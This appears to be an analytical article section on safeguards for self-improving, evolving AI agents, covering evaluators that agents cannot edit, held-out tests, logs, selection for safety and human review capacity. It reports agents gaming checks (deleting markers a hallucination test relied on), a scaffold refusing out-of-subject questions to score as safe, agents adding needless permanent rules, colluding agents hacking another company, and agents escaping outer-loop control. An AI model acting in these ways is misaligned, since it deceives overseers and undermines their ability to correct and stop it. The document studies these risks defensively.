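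A sandbox that separates agents from the outside world may still leave them connected to one another. In Hyperagents, a meta agent can read the whole archive of earlier agents and their results. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that coordinated through unintended channels and hacked another company. It concludes that safety properties of single agents often don't carry over to groups. Agents that share an archive may therefore need to be tested as a group as well as individually.

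### Parts that agents cannot edit

An agent that edits its own architecture could remove safety restrictions in that code or find a way to get answers without doing the task. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) names both risks and puts all its safeguards out of the agent's reach, including a check that accepts edits only to the agent's own architecture and a scan of test logs for cheating. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents also kept the evaluator and the outer loop outside the agent's code.

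This prevents direct tampering, but an evaluator still has to examine something the agent produced. The agent that removed the markers a hallucination check relied on got a perfect score without changing the check. Developers can reduce this problem by having the outer loop record tool use, so the evaluator doesn't depend on records from the agent's own code.

Leaving agents to write their own checks is riskier. The survey by Zhou and colleagues cites work in which such checks approved invalid updates with high confidence, while external audits were more reliable. In 15 of 60 runs in another study it cites, agents added permanent rules to their code in response to failures that had never happened.

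Stopping current systems is easy because no agent runs or reproduces unless the outer loop starts it. A hyperagent has access to the number of remaining iterations but cannot add more. If agents could start copies of themselves on other machines, switching off the outer loop would no longer stop the population. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

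### Held-out tasks and independent evaluators

Hyperagents divides its paper-review tasks into three sets of 100. Agents can study their results on the training set, while the other two sets are used to choose parents and to run the final test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps test answers from leaking to the agents but doesn't stop them from gaming the training tasks.

Held-out tasks reveal a trick that inflates scores only if the trick fails on them. A grader that mishandles spreadsheet formulas will inflate scores on held-out spreadsheets too, so at least one evaluator should work differently. Zhou and colleagues recommend separating held-out tasks from the rest by project, date or type of bug, because a random split can put closely related tasks in both groups.

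In a process with no set end, held-out tasks also gradually stop being an independent test, because they influence selection whenever developers change a run in response to a held-out result. Developers can replace the tasks periodically or make the tests harder. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) first evolves agent architectures on a fixed benchmark, then evolves attacks that expose weaknesses in the most robust ones. It keeps an attack only if the underlying task remains usable, since agents' results on an impossible task would not show whether they are safe.

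### Change records and reversal

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every agent's code changes and test results. Hyperagents also logs prompts, tool calls and failures. A study by He used the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs to examine whether edits were targeted, and reading the code exposed the agent that had cheated on the hallucination check.

When each child has one parent, the family tree also shows how far a bad change may have spread. A reviewer who finds one in an agent can check all of that agent's descendants. The tree is not enough when agents read the work of other lineages, because a trick can pass to an agent that isn't a descendant. A complete record therefore has to include what each agent read. In Shang and colleagues' skill store, for example, bad advice remained after its source was gone.

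Restoring an old version doesn't undo actions outside the system, such as sending a message or publishing code, so how fully a run can be reversed depends on how well the sandbox contained it. People also have to be able to understand the records. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* treats human oversight of everything the system does as a key safeguard, but calls it clearly inadequate on its own for systems that also retrain their weights.

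### Archiving, breeding and deployment

The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every viable child, which suits a search but would be a poor way to choose software for customers. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy any of the evolved agents in real development work.

Zhou and colleagues similarly separate proposing a change from adopting it. Waiting to adopt a change allows more testing but delays any benefit. They suggest that small, reversible changes, such as a new note in memory, can often take effect early, while changes to the architecture usually need broader tests for lost abilities. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a typical gate before adoption that combines unit tests, regression tests and safety checks. Statistical acceptance tests can also keep out agents that scored well only by luck.

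Evolving systems also need a rule for which archived agents may reproduce. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* proposes using safety tests to validate each agent before it edits the next one. An agent that failed could stay in the archive as a record but not reproduce. The population might lose some useful descendants, but the agent would not pass its fault on to children of its own.

### Selecting for safety

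A gate rejects unsafe agents after they appear. Selection can also favour safer ones from the start. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, evolved scaffolds, which are programs that organise several language-model calls into a team. The scaffolds used GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes. Starting from seven handwritten scaffolds, the system repeated these steps:

1. It tested each new scaffold on a capability benchmark and on 100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A language model judged the answers using yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude.
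2. It grouped scaffolds with similar names and code.
3. Within each group, it kept a scaffold as a possible parent unless another was better on one score and at least as good on the other. Together, these parents are called the Pareto front.
4. Claude edited one parent or combined two, and produced ten new scaffolds per generation.

Two of the handwritten scaffolds show how the third step works. On DROP, a reading test, one scored 78.0 for capability and 25.8 for safety, and the other scored 71.4 and 40.8. Neither beats the other on both scores, so both could become parents. A third scaffold, with 66.6 and 29.2, would drop out if it were in the same group as the second, which scores higher on both.

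Rosser and Foerster ran the system for 20 generations on each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They also measured helpfulness on a separate set of questions that they did not use to choose parents. The table gives results on held-out questions.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
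| DROP | Best handwritten score on each measure | 78.0 | 40.8 | 87.2 |
| DROP | Most capable evolved | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| DROP | Safest evolved, chosen as best | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | Best handwritten score on each measure | 81.6 | 40.8 | 87.2 |
| MMLU | Most capable evolved | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| MMLU | Safest evolved, chosen as best | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | Best handwritten score on each measure | 32.4 | 40.8 | 87.2 |
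| GPQA | Most capable evolved | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| GPQA | Safest evolved | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| GPQA | Chosen as best | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4% for the chosen scaffolds over the safest handwritten one. Safety roughly doubled in two runs and rose by a fifth in the third.

They also say that capability stayed the same or improved. The MMLU results fit this claim better than the DROP results, where the chosen scaffold scored 16 points below the most capable handwritten one. The 21% capability gain reported on GPQA is for the most capable scaffold, not the one chosen as best.

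The safest GPQA scaffold gamed the safety test. Rosser and Foerster say such scaffolds give trivially safe answers, for example by refusing any question outside their subject. They excluded these scaffolds, although this one had a higher total across all three scores than the scaffold they chose (176.0 to 172.8). *Evolution Under Fire* tries to avoid the problem by requiring adequate task performance before it compares architectures on safety.

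In another experiment, Rosser and Foerster reversed the safety score, so the system selected for capability and unsafe answers. They did not instruct the model writing the changes to make the scaffolds unsafe. After ten generations on DROP, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the prompts, compared with 76.8% for the most harmful handwritten one. The two scaffolds had almost the same DROP score, so a capability test alone would not have revealed the difference.

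Rosser and Foerster's results don't support their conclusion that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones. Harmfulness rose by only 4.8 points, which is within the margin of error, whereas safety rose by about 44 points in two of the earlier runs. Those runs had twice as many generations, but the smaller gain still isn't evidence that the search was easier.

The safety measurements may also be unreliable. One handwritten scaffold scored 18.0 for safety in the first experiment, but its result on the reversed test implies a score of 53.6, and the stated margins of error are only about 6 points. The other six scaffolds' scores differed by less than 8 points between the experiments.

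### Safety properties that the score omits

Selection can improve or worsen a property that the score doesn't measure. Safety rose modestly when Rosser and Foerster selected for capability alone, but AFlow's search for better coding workflows made refusals much rarer.

Developers could add more safety properties to the score, but each would need its own test, and agents could exploit those tests too. Developers should therefore keep some safety tests out of selection, as AgentBreeder did with its helpfulness questions.

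Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine could select for safety and transparency, as it did for coding ability. They also warn that selection could amplify misalignment over generations if the tests miss important properties.

### Limits on prediction

It would be safer to know what a new agent will do before running it. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits how far this is possible. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always say correctly whether it ever outputs the word "delete". Someone could then take any program M and write a new program that does two things:

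1. It runs M and discards M's output.
2. It outputs "delete".

The new program outputs "delete" only if M eventually finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. A similar argument applies to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

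The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, always answers and is always right. A checker that may answer "don't know" is still possible, and so is one for a restricted programming language. People can also verify particular programs. For example, engineers have proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its formal specification. They can also always find out what a program does in its first million steps on a given input by running it for that long.

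For an agent built on a language model, a full proof is impractical for the reasons that led the Darwin Gödel Machine to rely on tests. A proof could still establish some useful facts that hold whatever the model outputs, such as that no command from an agent can alter the evaluator's files. Such a proof is about the boundary around the agents, so it covers every generation as long as that boundary never changes.

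### Reviewing versions fast enough

People can read each version instead, as long as they keep up. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main SWE-bench run produced 80 agents in about two weeks. If a reviewer needs an hour for each agent's code changes and test results, the whole run takes 80 hours to review, so one person working 40 hours a week could just keep up.

A system running 100 times as fast would produce 8,000 agents in the same period and need 100 reviewers. With one reviewer, the backlog of unread agents would grow by 7,920 every two weeks. An hour may also become too little time to review each agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic more complex and harder to interpret.

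Reading a random sample of versions works for common faults but not for rare ones. If one version in 100 contains a harmful change, a reviewer who reads 80 has a 55% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). If only one in 1,000 does, the chance falls to 8%.

Reviewing only the agents that people want to deploy takes much less time than reviewing all of them. The best SWE-bench agent came from six edits, so reviewing its whole lineage would take six hours at an hour per edit. The best agent in the Group-Evolving Agents experiment had 17 ancestors, which would take 17 hours to review. But unreviewed agents would still run and reproduce inside the sandbox.

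Automated review could help with those. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment caught almost every cheat, but a reviewer may do worse with unexpected kinds of cheating. The outer loop could also pause whenever the backlog got too long. This would keep people in charge, but the process could go only as fast as they can read.

### Control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that open-ended processes are harder to steer than ordinary optimisation. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the process rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but the designer of an open-ended process rewards something that might lead to interesting results. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and intelligence was one result among many.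 Humans then developed aims of their own and invented birth control, which limits the reproduction that evolution rewarded.

Attempts to steer living populations have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without fixing the problem they were brought in to solve. Agents that reproduce only through an outer loop are more like the foxes, because their reproduction is controlled from outside the population.

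*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. "Necessarily" seems too strong, because a badly designed system can be slow, repetitive and unsafe, and fixing it could improve all three. The trade-off applies once the easy improvements are gone, as on a Pareto front. Sheth and colleagues want designers to state the balance openly and suit it to the use, with slower exploration in drug discovery, for example, and less novelty in self-driving cars. They don't ask for broad limits on creativity.

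Fixed limits protect the evaluator from tampering, make runs comparable, and give people a small, unchanging part to inspect. They also restrict what the system can discover. Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its fixed tasks and scoring may be partly responsible. They point out that every real system has a fixed boundary, and would like to move it outward to include the outer loop, the evaluation, the execution environment and eventually the hardware.

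Evolving systems can also invent useful checks. One hyperagent was accepting 99% of the papers it reviewed and was right only 49% of the time. It had added code to detect this kind of bias, and after a correction its accuracy rose to 63%. However, selection favoured a fix because the bias was lowering the agent's score, and it would not favour fixing a fault that raises the score.

The one direct trial of letting agents change more of the system gives little reason to do so soon. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average test score across paper review and robotics was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. The newest agent's code chose the next parents, so an agent could in principle have favoured its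 own descendants.

Tasks and tests can change without the agents controlling them. A separate process can propose harder tests, as in *Evolution Under Fire*, while people or fixed code decide which to adopt. *OMNI* (2023) guides an open-ended search with a model of what people find interesting, and suggests updating that model with human or AI feedback, partly to avoid dangerous tasks. The search would then be free to explore within limits that people can revise, but *OMNI* says more research is needed on how well this would work.

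Ecoffet and colleagues propose a low-stakes way to measure how much control is possible. A search would have to find good solutions in some categories without ever producing a high-scoring one in a forbidden category. They also suggest copying a run partway through and letting the copies continue separately. If the copies soon produced very different agents, a safety test of one run would not reliably predict the safety of the next.
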